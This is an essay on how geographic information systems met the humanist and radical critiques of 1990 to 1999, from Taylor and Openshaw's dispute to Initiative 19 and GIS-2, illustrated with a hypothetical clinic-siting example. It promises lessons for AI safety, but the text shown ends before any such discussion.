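# How geographic information systems absorbed the social critique of the 1990s, and what AI safety can learn from it

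## Geography and GIS before 1990

A geographic information system (GIS) is software and data for storing, combining, analysing and mapping information tied to places. City engineers use one to track water pipes, insurers to price risk by address, and armies to plan movements over terrain. Wright, Goodchild and Proctor (1997), in *GIS: Tool or Science?*, trace the name to the early 1960s, when Roger Tomlinson coined it for the Government of Canada. In 1969 Jack and Laura Dangermond founded the company now called Esri to help clients plan land use. The company later turned to selling the software it had written for those jobs, according to *Mapping science*, a short history from the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

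From 1990, human geographers, who study people, societies and places, attacked GIS in print. They objected to its theory of knowledge, its use in surveillance and war, and the power it gave to large institutions. Within a few years, some of the critics were working with GIS researchers on a research programme called Initiative 19. This history is relevant to AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, because that field now faces outside critics too, and geographers have had more than thirty years to see the results of their dispute.

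### Choosing a building site

Most GIS work depends on layers. A layer holds one kind of information about an area, and every item in it has coordinates, so the software can line the layer up with any other layer of the same area.

Suppose a town council needs a clinic site with at least one hectare of dry land and an average slope under five degrees. The council has three map layers. The land registry drew the parcels as closed outlines, each with an owner and an area attached. A water agency drew the flood zone, also as an outline. The slope layer is a grid of small squares, each with a slope value that the software calculates from the heights of neighbouring squares. The layers came from different offices in different years, and only their coordinates connect them.

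To perform the overlay, the software lays the flood outline over the parcels and cuts each parcel where the outline crosses it, leaving a wet piece and a dry piece. It then measures the dry piece, averages the slope squares inside it, and compares both numbers with the council's rules.

| Parcel | Total area | Area in flood zone | Dry area | Average slope of dry area | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
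| A | 1.2 ha | 0.7 ha | 0.5 ha | 2° | Too small |
| B | 2.0 ha | 0 | 2.0 ha | 14° | Too steep |
| C | 1.5 ha | 0.2 ha | 1.3 ha | 4° | Suitable |

Parcel C is the best choice. A clerk could compare these three parcels on tracing paper. The main practical reason to use GIS is that it can do the same for thirty thousand parcels, which nobody could do by hand.

Now suppose that families living nearby hold a spring on parcel C to be sacred, along with some of the ground around it. One family would include only the spring and its banks, another would include the whole hillside, and a third would rather not tell a council officer at all. The software needs a closed outline, and the families have not agreed on one. The analyst can pick a boundary, which will look as firm on the screen as the registry's, or leave the place out, which will make parcel C look the same as a parcel that means nothing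 to anyone.

Drawing the flood line also takes judgement, because engineers have to decide how rare a flood to plan for. But engineers have a procedure for making that decision, and the families may not want one.

In *Epistemological critiques* (2017), an entry in a reference work for GIS teachers, Agnieszka Leszczynski explains that a GIS works well for things that people can measure and count, that mostly stay put, and that preferably have clear edges, but works poorly for attachment to a place. She cites the geographers Michael Brown and Larry Knopp, who worked on a map for a lesbian and gay history museum project in the American Northwest. By plotting people and events as points, they could show a group that mapmakers had usually left out, but they found no good way to plot what the places had meant to people.

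This limit is real but easy to overstate. Leszczynski points out that being unable to draw a sacred place is not the same as denying that it exists. Later tools also loosened the limit somewhat. On Wikimapia, an editable online map, contributors can draw several overlapping outlines for the same neighbourhood. The council's analyst could also store three outlines for the spring, but that would not accommodate the family that preferred to say nothing.

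### The quantitative revolution and its critics

Geographers had been arguing about measurement for decades before GIS reached most of their departments. In the 1950s and 1960s, many of them turned away from describing regions one at a time and started looking for general laws of location, using statistics and, increasingly, computers. Geographers call this the quantitative revolution. Waldo Tobler proposed the best known of these laws, that everything is related to everything else, but near things are more related than distant things.

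Brian Berry represented the movement's data as a table, with places along one side and their characteristics along the other. The table can be read to describe a single place or to see how one characteristic varies from place to place. The council's table of parcels is a small example, and much of what a GIS does is build and query such tables.

The critics called the philosophy behind this work positivism, which in the GIS debate meant the view that knowledge comes from objective, value-free observation of measurable facts. Leszczynski describes a stricter doctrine, logical positivism, which holds that laws must be built from facts that anyone can check by observation, prove by logic or mathematics, and reproduce. It also treats society as an extension of nature, so researchers should be able to predict how people behave much as physicists predict how objects behave. In economics and much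 of spatial science, that meant assuming that people act rationally for their own gain.

Human geographers turned against quantitative geography in the 1970s. Derek Gregory's book *Ideology, Science and Human Geography* (1977) portrayed the quantifiers as latter-day Victorians, heirs to a nineteenth-century theory of science. In his July 1990 editorial *GKS*, the political geographer Peter Taylor called this attack clever because it moved the argument on to philosophy, and cruel because it placed the discipline's great modernisers in the past. Humanists, who wanted to know how people experienced the places they lived in, joined the attack, as did radicals, who wanted to explain those places by deeper social structures. Both groups thought a pattern on a map explained very little by itself. If a map showed bronchitis clustering in a few streets, a humanist would ask what life in those streets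 was like, while a radical would ask why the poorest tenants lived next to the factory.

The criticism went further in the 1980s. John Pickles, a geographer who became one of the main critics of GIS, describes it in *Arguments, debates, and dialogues* (1999). Human geographers came to doubt that space was a neutral container for objects. They studied how politics and gender shape the spaces people live in, and they questioned whether the methods of natural science suited the study of social life at all.

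Many quantitative geographers answered the charge of positivism by saying that they had never held the philosophy and could not have listed its tenets. Taylor half concedes this when he says the critics left them with "a discredited philosophy that they did not know they possessed". A researcher can rely on assumptions without having read the philosophers who stated them. But refuting a doctrine that few practitioners knowingly hold gives them little reason to work differently, and on the whole they did not. By Taylor's account, the quantifiers lost the philosophical argument in the 1970s but still came out ahead in the 1980s because planners and companies outside the universities wanted to buy what they made.

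The two camps also read different books. Pickles recalled, in a passage that the geographer Matthew Wilson quotes, that GIS students rarely encountered the debates about philosophy of science and social theory.

### Harley on maps and power

In 1989, Brian Harley, a historian of cartography at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, published the argument that did most to connect maps with politics. It mainly criticized printed maps.

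In *Deconstructing the Map*, Harley starts from two sets of rules that mapmakers follow. The technical rules, which mapmakers write down in manuals, cover measurement, projection and classification. The social rules are usually unwritten, and Harley sums up one of them as "the more powerful, the more prominent". He cites Louis Marin's study of a map of Paris that the king's engineer, Jacques Gomboust, surveyed in 1652. The map shows churches and important mansions as recognisable drawings, but uses one identical mark for all ordinary houses. On Harley's account, Gomboust did not need an instruction to do this because everyone around him took the ranking for granted.

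Harley extends his argument from seventeenth-century maps to modern ones with Denis Wood and John Fels's reading of the official highway map of North Carolina, which the state distributed in millions of copies. The back carries a welcome from the governor and a motorist's prayer, and the front has the state flag, bird, flower and insect. Harley expects cartographers to object that this is a promotional road map and that a proper scientific map would have none of these things. He replies that a plain and accurate design is itself a way of claiming authority, as a coat of arms once was.

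Harley then divides the power in maps into two kinds. External power, the familiar kind, belongs to the patron who pays for a map or the state that uses maps to fix its borders, run its army and control its population. Mapmakers exercise internal power when they decide which categories to include, what to simplify and what to leave off. He insists that they mostly exercise it without intending to.

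The clinic example involves both kinds of power. The council has external power because it ordered the analysis and will use it to justify a decision. Internal power belonged to the official who decided that the parcel layer would have a column for the legal owner but none for people who visit the spring. That official may have retired years before anyone thought of a clinic.

Harley brings up GIS early in the essay. He thought mapmakers' scientific rhetoric was becoming "more strident" as they took up computers, and he cited two signs of this. *The American Cartographer* was about to be renamed *Cartography and Geographical Information Systems*, and the British Cartographic Society had proposed separate definitions of cartography for the public and for professionals, of which only the public one included the word "art".

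The essay gives strong evidence about what goes into maps, since anyone can check it against Gomboust's map of Paris. Its evidence about how maps affect their readers is weaker. Harley asks whether bland road atlases have changed how Americans see their country, and whether uniform maps make it easier to act on places without thinking of the consequences, but he leaves these as questions. He also says little about computer analysis, which may produce a ranked list of sites without anyone looking at a map.

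### Posts and money

All of this would have caused less anger if GIS had been cheap. It needed machines, technicians, training and regular upgrades, and it came to departments that were short of money and unsure of their standing.

The case for spending the money goes back at least to 1983, when Jerome Dobson of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Tennessee, published an essay in *The Professional Geographer*. *Automated geography* (Dobson, 1983) proposed combining computer mapping, satellite imagery, GIS, spatial statistics and modelling into a single way of working, for problems too large to handle by hand. Dobson thought automation could help every kind of geography, including humanistic geography, though he expected applied scientists to adopt it most. He told departments to prepare for a major shift toward computer instruction in the late 1980s, and he promised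 that it would lead to better policy advice and "a generally more viable discipline", a phrase that suggests geographers were worried about their field's prospects.

Pickles was a graduate student at Pennsylvania State University around this time. In an interview with Crampton and Wilson in *Harley and Friday Harbor* (2015), he recalls that between 1978 and 1984 the benefits of the technology were not yet evident and "you had to believe in the promise". He says that belief was enough to change where departments spent their money. This is a critic's memory from thirty years later, but it fits the complaint others made at the time that the costs came well before the results.

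Terry Jordan made that complaint as president of the Association of American Geographers. In his newsletter column in 1988, he dismissed GIS as "non-intellectual expertise", a phrase that Wright and colleagues quote. Pickles places him with the discipline's old guard, who thought GIS was a technical skill with pretensions and expected the fad to pass. Pickles writes that most geographers in the 1980s encountered GIS through requests for budget and faculty posts, and through faint printouts that looked like Cubist paintings. The opposition therefore included both traditionalists such as Jordan and social theorists from the start. Traditionalists who cared little for Foucault or Derrida, the French philosophers on whom Harley drew, could still agree with the theorists that GIS was taking too much.

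The label mattered for practical reasons. Wright and colleagues explain that a department could teach GIS only to undergraduates if it was a tool, whereas a science was a proper research specialty for professors and doctoral students, with corresponding posts.

The NSF backed research on GIS in 1988, the year of Jordan's column. It had invited bids in 1987 for a national centre whose main mission would be "basic research on geographic analysis utilizing GIS". The University of Maine, the State University of New York at Buffalo and the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) bid together. Writing the proposal took about three months, according to UCSB Geography's *The National Center for Geographic Information and Analysis*, a chapter of the department's own history. Hiring Michael Goodchild from Ontario was part of the strategy, because the bidders wanted him as first director. The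 NSF made the award on 19 August, and the National Center for Geographic Information and Analysis (NCGIA) opened on 1 December. Its budget was $1.1 million a year for five years, according to the NCGIA's first annual report.

The winning proposal was to remove the obstacles to using GIS well through a series of research initiatives, each lasting up to two years. Its five areas of work were spatial statistics, databases, artificial intelligence, visualisation, and social and economic issues. The centre had therefore promised some work on society before the critics of the 1990s asked for it, though in 1988 that meant studying obstacles to the adoption of GIS more than harm to the people being mapped.

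The job market had also shifted toward GIS. Taylor reported that by mid-1990 about half the advertisements for lecturers and assistant professors in Britain and the United States required expertise in GIS. He gave no count, and he was writing a deliberately provocative editorial, so the figure may be unreliable. But even if the true share was a third, new PhDs in social or cultural geography would have noticed the demand for GIS.

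### Three charges and two tests

Most of the critics' complaints after 1990 fall under three charges, which are worth separating because an answer to one may not answer the others.

The knowledge charge is that GIS brought positivism back into geography because its users treat what fits in the layers as all there is to know. In the clinic example, the problem under this charge is the missing spring. The surveillance charge concerns people more than places. The parcel layer already links names to addresses, and a company or a police force can join it to purchases, debts or arrests. Critics added that armies had paid for much of the technology and used it to choose targets. The power charge is about who owns the data, who can afford the system and whose views are heard. The council can bring a map to a public meeting, and the families near the spring probably cannot.

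Giving those families their own GIS would partly answer the charge about power but not the one about knowledge, since they would still have to draw an outline. It might also make surveillance worse by putting a private place on file.

Universities, funders and professional bodies responded with research programmes, codes of ethics, courses and new ways of making maps. The tests for each response are whether it lasted, meaning it was still running ten years after it began, and whether it changed what practitioners do.

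A response can pass one test and fail the other. If the council's analyst has signed a code of ethics but still runs the same three layers and recommends parcel C, the code has survived without changing her practice. If she talks to the people near the spring before she runs the overlay, and the council then builds somewhere else, her practice has changed, even if the course that taught her to ask closed years ago. Survival is much easier to establish than a change in practice, because professional bodies keep their codes on file and universities list their courses, but hardly anyone records the sites that a council decided to leave alone.

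## The dispute of 1990 to 1994

Taylor's two-page editorial *GKS* opened the dispute in *Political Geography Quarterly* in July 1990. It began with a magazine article that had called geography an "academic imperialist" in Thatcher's Britain. The government had included geography in the core curriculum for schools but left out politics, economics and sociology. Taylor thought this was because geography looked like a factual subject, and he believed GIS was bringing the same preference for facts into the universities.

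The initials stand for "geographical knowledge systems", his name for what the quantifiers of the 1960s had tried to build. For Taylor, knowledge consists of ideas that scholars have joined into a system, while information consists of single facts recorded separately. His example of a bare fact is that Test matches (international cricket games) are no longer played in Dacca. Someone who knows how Bangladesh separated from Pakistan could fit that fact into an account of the region, but without the account it is only trivia. Taylor charged that the quantifiers, having lost the argument about knowledge in the 1970s, had retreated to information, where that argument did not apply. He called the result "a most naive empiricism".

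Taylor also had a more practical complaint, that the software will draw a pattern from any facts that have locations, so a geographer can map crime one week and bronchitis the next. He called this "anti-geography" because if a criminologist and a doctor then have to explain the maps, the geographer has served two other disciplines and added nothing to geography.

Taylor's argument is about the health of a university discipline. He hardly mentions the people on the maps, and of the three charges against GIS he makes only the one about knowledge. He also ends more gently than his reputation suggests. He writes that GIS and GKS "both need each other" because nobody can sustain a career on patterns alone, and he expects the new quantifiers to return to explanation. In his last sentence, he asks how GIS could be useful in political geography.

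### Openshaw's reply and the exchange that followed

Stan Openshaw taught in the same department as Taylor, at the University of Newcastle, so the most heated part of the dispute was between colleagues. He replied in May 1991 with *A View on the GIS crisis in Geography* (Openshaw, 1991), in which he asked how there could be knowledge without information. He thought most of geography had the opposite problem from the one Taylor described, since it rested on very little evidence, a good deal of untestable theory, and a strong tradition of storytelling. He found it absurd to accuse people of holding a philosophy they had never considered.

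Taylor had warned of a geographer who wanders from crime to bronchitis, but Openshaw welcomed the idea. He described a geographer of the near future who studies river networks on Mars on Monday and cancer in Bristol on Tuesday, and gets through London, the Amazon and Los Angeles by the weekend. "What of it?" he asked. He argued that geography had broken into pieces like Humpty Dumpty, and that a shared information system could hold the pieces together without forcing anyone to agree on philosophy, because nearly everything geographers study has a location.

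He also argued, more practically, that GIS drew most of its strength from outside geography and so would keep growing whatever geographers decided. If they refused it, outsiders would wonder why the discipline had disowned its own core, and would act accordingly. This argument has held up better than the one about Humpty Dumpty. It gives a department a reason to teach GIS, but does not rebut the charge that GIS users mistake information for knowledge.

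Some geographers complained that GIS was poor at handling processes, meaning the chains of cause and effect behind a pattern. Openshaw conceded more on this point than his tone suggests, writing that it was entirely correct as a criticism of GIS. He expected later systems to absorb models of process, and he predicted that neural networks would replace much of the existing statistical and mathematical toolkit within five to ten years. But he argued that if the critics could not show that their own accounts of process were true, they were writing fairy tales, which might help people think but could not replace evidence. He allowed that geography needed both "soft" social science and "hard" spatial science.

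The concession still held four years later. In Davies's press feature *Chart hits?* (1995), the Southampton geographer David Martin described failing to model tides and water quality in the Solent with GIS. The software could represent continuous time only by storing a separate layer for every day of the year, which would have cost far too much.

People remembered Openshaw's paper for its abuse. He compared some opponents to parasites that despise their host but cannot leave it. He accused others of disguising their fear of computers with pseudo-philosophy, adding misquotations from famous dead people, and waiting five years for the mood to turn. He said that anyone who could not live with an emphasis on maps was probably not a geographer and might as well leave. He guessed, without citing a source, that between 50 and 80 per cent of geographers felt threatened in some way.

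Michael Goodchild of the NCGIA also answered Taylor in 1991, in *Just the Facts*, a short piece for *Political Geography Quarterly*. His more consequential answer came in 1992, when he called for a science of geographic information. According to Pickles in *Arguments, debates, and dialogues*, this science was to study the effects of GIS as well as its possibilities. In effect, Goodchild granted that the field needed more theory, but proposed that the people who built GIS should supply much of it.

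Taylor and Mark Overton replied to Openshaw later in 1991. They objected to the picture of a world simply filling up with data. Somebody has to decide to collect data and pay for it, and poor countries have less data, and worse data. Taylor was still making a version of this argument in 1995, when he told Davies that statistics are "state-istics". Governments produce most of them, so statistics describe the world in the units that governments care about and are bad at describing anything that crosses borders, such as a global culture or an environmental problem. This is a better objection than the one in the 1990 editorial, because an analyst can check who collected a layer, for what purpose, and which places it covers thinly.

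Gordon Clark, an economic geographer, then informally polled his postmodernist friends. The title of his 1992 commentary, *GIS: What Crisis?*, suggests that they saw no crisis. A poll of friends is weak evidence, but no weaker than the evidence for Openshaw's figure of 50 to 80 per cent, and it raised the possibility that many of the supposed enemies of GIS had given it little thought.

Openshaw's rejoinder followed in 1992. Pickles counts both it and the 1991 paper as calls for a more open and flexible GIS, and reports that Openshaw dismissed Taylor's attack as "knockabout stuff". Openshaw also wanted to replace the word "crisis" with "creative tensions" between projects that sometimes competed and sometimes helped each other, which is close to Taylor's conclusion two years earlier.

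### The "first full-scale GIS war"

In 1992 Neil Smith, a Marxist geographer, shifted the dispute from university posts to deaths in war. His essay *Real Wars, Theory Wars* opened with the sentence "The war against Iraq in 1990–91 was the first full-scale GIS war." In the next sentence he gave an estimate of 200,000 Iraqis killed. Pickles quotes both sentences in *Arguments, debates, and dialogues* and calls their ambiguity purposeful, since they could be read as blaming either the war or GIS for the deaths. Smith titled the essay's first part "GIS über Alles". Many GIS researchers concluded that he was calling them fascists, or something close to it. Pickles, a fellow critic, later called the essay "incendiary" when speaking to Crampton and Wilson.

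The death toll was uncertain when Smith wrote. In March 1991 the US defence secretary, Dick Cheney, said that the Iraqi dead were undoubtedly in the tens of thousands but that nobody was likely to ever know the number, according to the *Los Angeles Times* report *Number of Iraqis Killed in War May Never Be Known* (1991). In July the campaign group Greenpeace estimated 162,400 to 219,400 deaths, as Green Left's *Gulf War casualties continue* (1991) reported. The estimate covered deaths up to the middle of that month, including those after the fighting stopped. Smith's figure falls within this range and may have come from it.

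A year after his essay, the demographer Beth Osborne Daponte published a more careful estimate in *A Case Study in Estimating Casualties from War and Its Aftermath* (1993). She projected the 1987 census forward and applied normal death rates to estimate that about 110,000 Iraqis would have died in 1991 without a war. About 37 of every thousand babies would normally have died in their first year, but a survey in August 1991 put the figure at 93. She extended the higher rates to every age group and estimated about 111,000 extra deaths from disease and from the collapse of electricity, transport and supplies, including some 70,000 children under fifteen. Adding soldiers, civilians killed by weapons, and people killed in the violence after the war brought her total to about 205,000.

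In *The Wages of War*, Conetta (2003) counted only people killed directly. Captured officers had reported average losses of 2.5 per cent among Iraqi field troops under air attack. Conetta applied that rate to the 360,000 soldiers thought to be in the area, which gives 9,000 deaths. After adding deaths from ground battles and strikes on bases, he estimated that between 20,000 and 26,000 military personnel had died. For civilians, he accepted Daponte's count of about 3,500, which she made by checking eyewitness reports against Iraqi records province by province.

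| Source | Iraqi deaths counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | Lives claimed by the war | 200,000 |
| Greenpeace | Soldiers and civilians to mid-July 1991, including postwar deaths | 162,400 to 219,400 |
| Daponte | All deaths in 1991 beyond those expected without a war | About 205,000 |
| Conetta | Soldiers and civilians killed directly | About 23,500 to 29,500 |

Smith's number is therefore about right for the war and its aftermath together, but seven or eight times too high for people killed directly. The phrase "GIS war" brings to mind a missile hitting its target, yet more than half the people in Daponte's total died of illness in a country whose services had broken down. Smith could reply that accurate bombing of power stations helped cause that breakdown, which may well be true, but that link to GIS is longer and harder to trace. Daponte and Conetta sorted deaths by cause and circumstance,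 so their figures cannot show how many people would have lived if the planners had worked from paper maps.

Nobody in the dispute seems to have denied that the military used GIS in the Gulf. In an essay that Davies quotes, Jon Goss, another critic, called it one of the technology's most publicised successes. Openshaw accepted the point when Davies raised it with him, but argued that "it's not the technology that's evil, it's what people do with it".

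Goss also pointed out that the military had helped to pay for the development of computer mapping. This funding and responsibility for the bombing often came up together, but they are separate issues. The council's analyst has no part in any bombing if she overlays her flood zone and parcels using a routine that an army once paid for. But an engineer who takes elevation data that a civilian agency paid for and fits it to a cruise missile has some part in what the missile does. Responsibility depends on what people knew and what they could have refused to do, and the source of the money is a poor guide to either.

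Openshaw's defence therefore works for the analyst but not for the engineer, because designing and selling a weapon are also things people do. Military funding is more useful as evidence of why GIS developed some abilities early and others late.

### Lake's argument from positivism

Taylor had called GIS bad geography. In 1993 Robert Lake, writing on planning and applied geography, argued that it was also unethical, and that it was unethical because it was positivist. The argument runs roughly as follows:

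1. GIS is positivist by construction. The analyst stands apart from the people under study and records them as objects with fixed attributes.
2. A system of this kind cannot take in how those people see themselves, or how they differ from one another in ways that matter to them.
3. Treating people as objects is wrong in itself, even if the resulting plan does them good.
4. GIS is therefore ethically objectionable, and its users cannot repair it by adopting better data or a code of conduct.

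In the central passage, quoted in *The Devil's Software*, a post on a McGill University course blog, Lake says that GIS is unable "to comprehend and respect the subjective differences" among the individuals who become its data points. The post also notes that he put the duty to respect persons ahead of weighing good and bad results. Practitioners had already begun to discuss privacy, accuracy and ethical codes. According to *The World is Not So Easily Mapped Anymore*, a second post on the same blog, Lake regarded these as internal correctives that left the positivist assumptions unchanged.

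If Lake was right, much of what universities and professional bodies did in answer to the critics did not address the problem. Every analyst could follow a code of ethics for thirty years without correcting the wrong Lake described. So his first premise needs checking, namely that anyone who uses a formal representation, such as a table or a map layer, thereby accepts that knowledge is value-free.

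Using a GIS does not seem to require positivism. Positivism is a belief about where knowledge comes from, and two people who disagree about that can run the same overlay and get the same areas of land. A council's analyst might think a flood line is simply a fact. Her colleague might label the same line with the agency that drew it and how rare a flood the agency assumed, and tell the council that a more cautious agency would have drawn it higher up the hill.

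The Boundary Commission used GIS when it redrew Britain's parliamentary constituencies, and the geographer Ron Johnston told Davies that it did a much better job of making them as equal as possible. Equality between constituencies is a political principle rather than an empirical finding. The commission had stated that principle openly and used GIS to pursue it. Even Martin, whom Pickles had labelled "unashamedly boosterist", evidently rejected positivism, since he told Davies that these systems do not provide "a definitive objective model" of geographic reality.

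Daponte's study is hard to reconcile with the third premise. She calculated most of the child deaths in her estimate from rates and never had the children's names, so they are not even individual data points, and she could not respect the subjective differences among them. Yet she is open about her judgements, explaining why she distrusts one survey's prewar infant mortality figure and why she left migration out of her projection. Smith's moral accusation also needed a number of this kind. If it were always wrong to represent people as units, the critics would have had to give up counting the victims too. The second McGill post makes a related objection to Lake, that people need to build models to discuss the data and the choices behind a map.

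Part of Lake's argument still holds. He could say that Daponte had to defend her choices to other demographers, whereas a council officer looking at a finished map never learns that anyone made choices. Pickles describes the underlying disagreement as one about the role of theory. Empiricists use theory to explain the results of testing a model, while the critics think nobody can decide what to count without already having a theory. A GIS user can work either way, but the empiricist way is easier because the data usually come with categories already chosen.

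That leaves the weaker claim that GIS makes it easy to forget the judgements that went into the data. Because this claim is about habits, one could test it by watching analysts work. A code of ethics or a course could also help change those habits, but neither could fix the problem as Lake described it.

Lake's claims about the history of planning were stronger. He argued that the rise of GIS had "actively resurrected and rehabilitated" the rational model, in which planners fix a goal, compare the options and choose the most efficient. That could be true even if nothing in the software required planners to use the model. Pickles reports that Lake also found few publications in which supporters of GIS addressed the philosophical and ethical criticism.

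Daniel Sui worked in GIS himself, so GIS researchers could not dismiss him as someone who had never used the software. In 1994 he answered the criticism in *Urban Geography* with an article subtitled *Positivism, Post-Positivism, and Beyond*. Pickles groups him with Lake, as someone who argued against tying GIS to a positivist theory of knowledge and a rational model of planning. Lake thought the tie condemned GIS, but Sui wanted to loosen it and keep using GIS to study cities. Sui's position makes sense only if positivism comes from how people use the software and is not built into it.

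### What the quarrel achieved and what it cost

By then the critics had begun to narrow their claims. In 1993 *The Professional Geographer* held a forum to mark ten years since Dobson's essay on automated geography, and invited Goodchild and two critics, Pickles and Eric Sheppard. Both critics granted that GIS had legitimate uses. Sheppard asked in his title what kind of geography automation would produce, and for what kind of society. A GIS researcher could work on that question without agreeing that the whole field was a mistake. Looking back with Crampton and Wilson, Pickles said that Sheppard and Goodchild held very strong views but that neither doubted the value of having places to argue about them. In November 1993 members of both camps met at Friday Harbor, Washington.

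The dispute seems to have changed what people in GIS were willing to discuss. Jack Dangermond invited the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader to address Esri's users, and Nader argued for democratic access and public participation. In 1997 Wright, Goodchild and Proctor replied to Pickles in *Still Hoping to Turn That Theoretical Corner*, asking how it had taken GIS thirty years to begin questioning its own practice. Pickles himself judges that social theorists and GIS theorists had reached similar conclusions by different paths, so the critics cannot take all the credit. The speech and the article also don't show that any analyst worked differently.

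The tone of the dispute discouraged engagement. Sheppard complained in 1995 of heroic images and cruel caricatures. In *Arguments, debates, and dialogues*, Pickles writes that each side came to treat the other's arguments as unreasonable, and that "cultures of indifference" grew up on both sides. This indifference did little harm to GIS researchers, who by then had their own journals, conferences and funders and no longer needed the approval of theorists. It did more damage to the critics' work, because few of them followed the technology closely enough to notice that new practices within GIS were already undermining the positivist assumptions they were attacking.

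Openshaw and Taylor did not soften much, at least in public. By October 1995 they had left Newcastle, Openshaw for Leeds and Taylor for Loughborough, and Davies interviewed both. Openshaw divided geographers into "doers" and "watchers" and said that some of the critics were still living in the late 1970s. Taylor agreed that GIS was "a very practical, useful tool" but complained of a naive faith that better techniques would make a better world. He now wanted to know who controlled the tool and who benefited from it, questions he had not raised in the editorial that started the argument.

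Younger people were more receptive to the critique. Pickles told Crampton and Wilson that when he presented his 1991 paper on GIS and surveillance, GIS academics were suspicious, but practitioners and graduate students on GIS programmes liked it. He and his colleagues deliberately included students and younger scholars at Friday Harbor and in the meetings that followed.

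## From a reconciliation meeting to a research programme, 1993 to 1999

The NCGIA, the main American centre for GIS research, helped to pay for the Friday Harbor meeting on what was wrong with GIS. Two years later it took up the critics' questions as a research programme, Initiative 19. Pickles has given two accounts of how that happened, and only one mentions the centre's funder.

### The funder's part

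Pickles described the funder's role in a 2014 interview with Crampton and Wilson. He said that Eric Sheppard of the University of Minnesota had reviewed the NCGIA's proposal for the NSF and had insisted that the centre carry out the social research it promised. According to Pickles, no such research had appeared by the fourteenth or fifteenth initiative, so the NSF "stepped in asking for something to be done", which led to Initiative 19. He prefaced the part about Sheppard with "as I understand it". He was describing other people's dealings more than twenty years later, and was unsure at first whether Friday Harbor had led to the initiative or grown out of it.

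*Arguments, debates, and dialogues*, which he wrote in the late 1990s, gives the NSF no part in the story. In that account, people stimulated by Friday Harbor proposed an initiative on GIS and society to the NCGIA's board of directors, which approved it. *Empowerment, Marginalization and Public Participation GIS* (Craig, Harris and Weiner 1999) traces the same line from debates at geographers' annual meetings to Friday Harbor and then to Initiative 19. Trevor Harris and Daniel Weiner led the initiative, so they were well placed to know about any pressure from the NSF. But they were writing up a workshop that the NSF had paid for, which was not an obvious place to mention it.

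Part of the 2014 story is correct, since the NCGIA's winning proposal had promised some work on society. But Craig and colleagues also credit Initiatives 16 and 17 with drawing attention to the effects of GIS on society, which suggests that the centre had begun to address the subject before Initiative 19. The two accounts are compatible, since a funder can press for a programme that academics then design. However, the claim that the funder applied pressure rests on Pickles's memory, so it is plausible but unconfirmed.

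The board that had to approve the initiative was not an obvious ally of the critics. According to NCGIA's *Update*, its fourteen members in December 1992 included Jack Dangermond of Esri, executives from Intergraph and IBM, and Roberta Lenczowski of the Defense Mapping Agency. If the membership was similar in 1995, people from software vendors and a military mapping agency helped approve research into how vendors and armies had shaped GIS. They may have done so because the NSF pushed for it, because they were curious, or because they believed academic research on society was unlikely to hurt sales.

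### Friday Harbor and GIS-2

The meeting also owed something to a planned book. In 1991 Pickles met Brian Harley at a geographers' conference in Miami, and the two outlined a collection of essays on a bar napkin. Harley died that December, and Pickles continued alone. News of the plan reached GIS-L, an email list for GIS users, where people worried that such a book could damage the field's growing position. Pickles describes the meeting as one outgrowth of those discussions.

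The organisers came from both camps and included Pickles and Sheppard as well as Nick Chrisman, a GIS researcher at the University of Washington. Between fifteen and twenty people attended. By Pickles's account, a speaker would open a session with a few remarks, everyone would discuss them at length, and then smaller groups would argue separately. They talked about what happens to knowledge when a computer stores it as binary data, and how the choice of land-use categories affects the result of a land-use analysis. He remembers the meetings as "remarkably uncontentious", though as an organiser he may have been inclined to think so.

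Stan Openshaw, who had compared some opponents of GIS to parasites two years earlier, provided the moment that Pickles remembers best. He leaned forward in one session and said, "Oh, so what you're arguing is that people should participate!" Pickles agreed that it was. At some point Openshaw also supplied a name for what the critics wanted, GIS-2. (Pickles is not certain which of the early meetings Openshaw attended, though he places the remark at Friday Harbor.)

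Openshaw's summary put the critique in a form that GIS researchers could act on. They can do little about the charge of positivism, but they can build software that more people can use. However, the summary left out the charge about knowledge, which participation alone does not answer.

The fuller idea of GIS-2 did include an attempt to deal with knowledge. *Arguments, debates, and dialogues* uses "GIS-1" for the existing technology, which computerised the map industry. GIS-2 would be cheaper and easier to use, and would protect privacy. It would hold sketch maps, field notes and rival texts alongside standard map layers, all accessible from one interface. Above all, it would "preserve contradiction, inconsistency, and disputes" rather than force them into a single answer.

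For the clinic on parcel C, a GIS-2 could have kept the land registry's outline, two families' conflicting outlines of the sacred ground, and a recorded interview about the spring. The council would have seen that people disagreed, but it would still have had to choose a site, and a system that preserves disputes gives no rule for settling them. The list of requirements also included both wider access to information and stronger privacy, which conflict in the case of the family that wanted to tell the council nothing.

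The idea became narrower as it spread. The 1997 conference paper *public participation geographic information systems* distinguishes the two generations by their users, with GIS/1 supporting organisations and GIS/2 supporting public participation and personal use. By that definition, a residents' group with a simple mapping program might already have a GIS/2, even if the program required the spring to be drawn as a single closed outline. Pickles told Crampton and Wilson that a particular kind of "outreach" GIS had captured the idea. He had hoped for something closer to nineteenth-century public libraries, which working people had used to organise, and for an accompanying critique of social engineering.

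### The arguments of 1995

Sheppard and Tom Poiker published papers from Friday Harbor as a 1995 special issue of *Cartography and Geographic Information Systems*. Sheppard's article set out a research agenda and made two arguments about why GIS had turned out as it had.

One concerns logic. A GIS runs on a digital computer, and every digital computer follows the design of the Turing machine, an abstract device that carries out definite instructions one at a time. Sheppard thought this tied GIS to Aristotelian deductive logic, in which a statement is either true or false. The overlay in the clinic example works this way, since every point on a parcel is either inside the flood zone or outside it.

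This goes too far as a claim about computers. A computer that works in true-or-false logic can store the statement that a point belongs 70 per cent to the hillside, or that one family counts it as part of the hillside and another does not. O'Sullivan (2006) points out in *Geographical information science* that GIS researchers did later work on representing vagueness and uncertainty. The restriction comes from the data structures that agencies and vendors settled on, such as a closed outline with one value in each column, and they could have settled on others.

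Sheppard's other argument explains why they were not. During the Second World War, armed forces developed operations research, methods for reaching a well-defined goal as efficiently as possible. After the war, companies and government planners adopted these methods, and computers made them practical on a large scale. Sheppard argued that "large institutional actors favour, and finance, those developments meeting their needs". Pickles concluded from this that tools for surveillance and control had become more common than tools for public participation because the buyers had been armies, corporations and public administrations.

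*Arguments, debates, and dialogues* includes a case in which Native North Americans had reopened claims to land ceded in the nineteenth century, and the parties used GIS to examine them. The databases held property boundaries as well as forests, although a boundary is as intangible as the sacredness of a spring. The GIS had definite boundaries to copy because states have spent centuries paying surveyors and registrars to decide where they run. This counts against an argument that a defender of GIS might make, that nobody suppressed the alternatives and that software stores rivers and roads because they are easy to store and leaves out sacred places because they are intangible.

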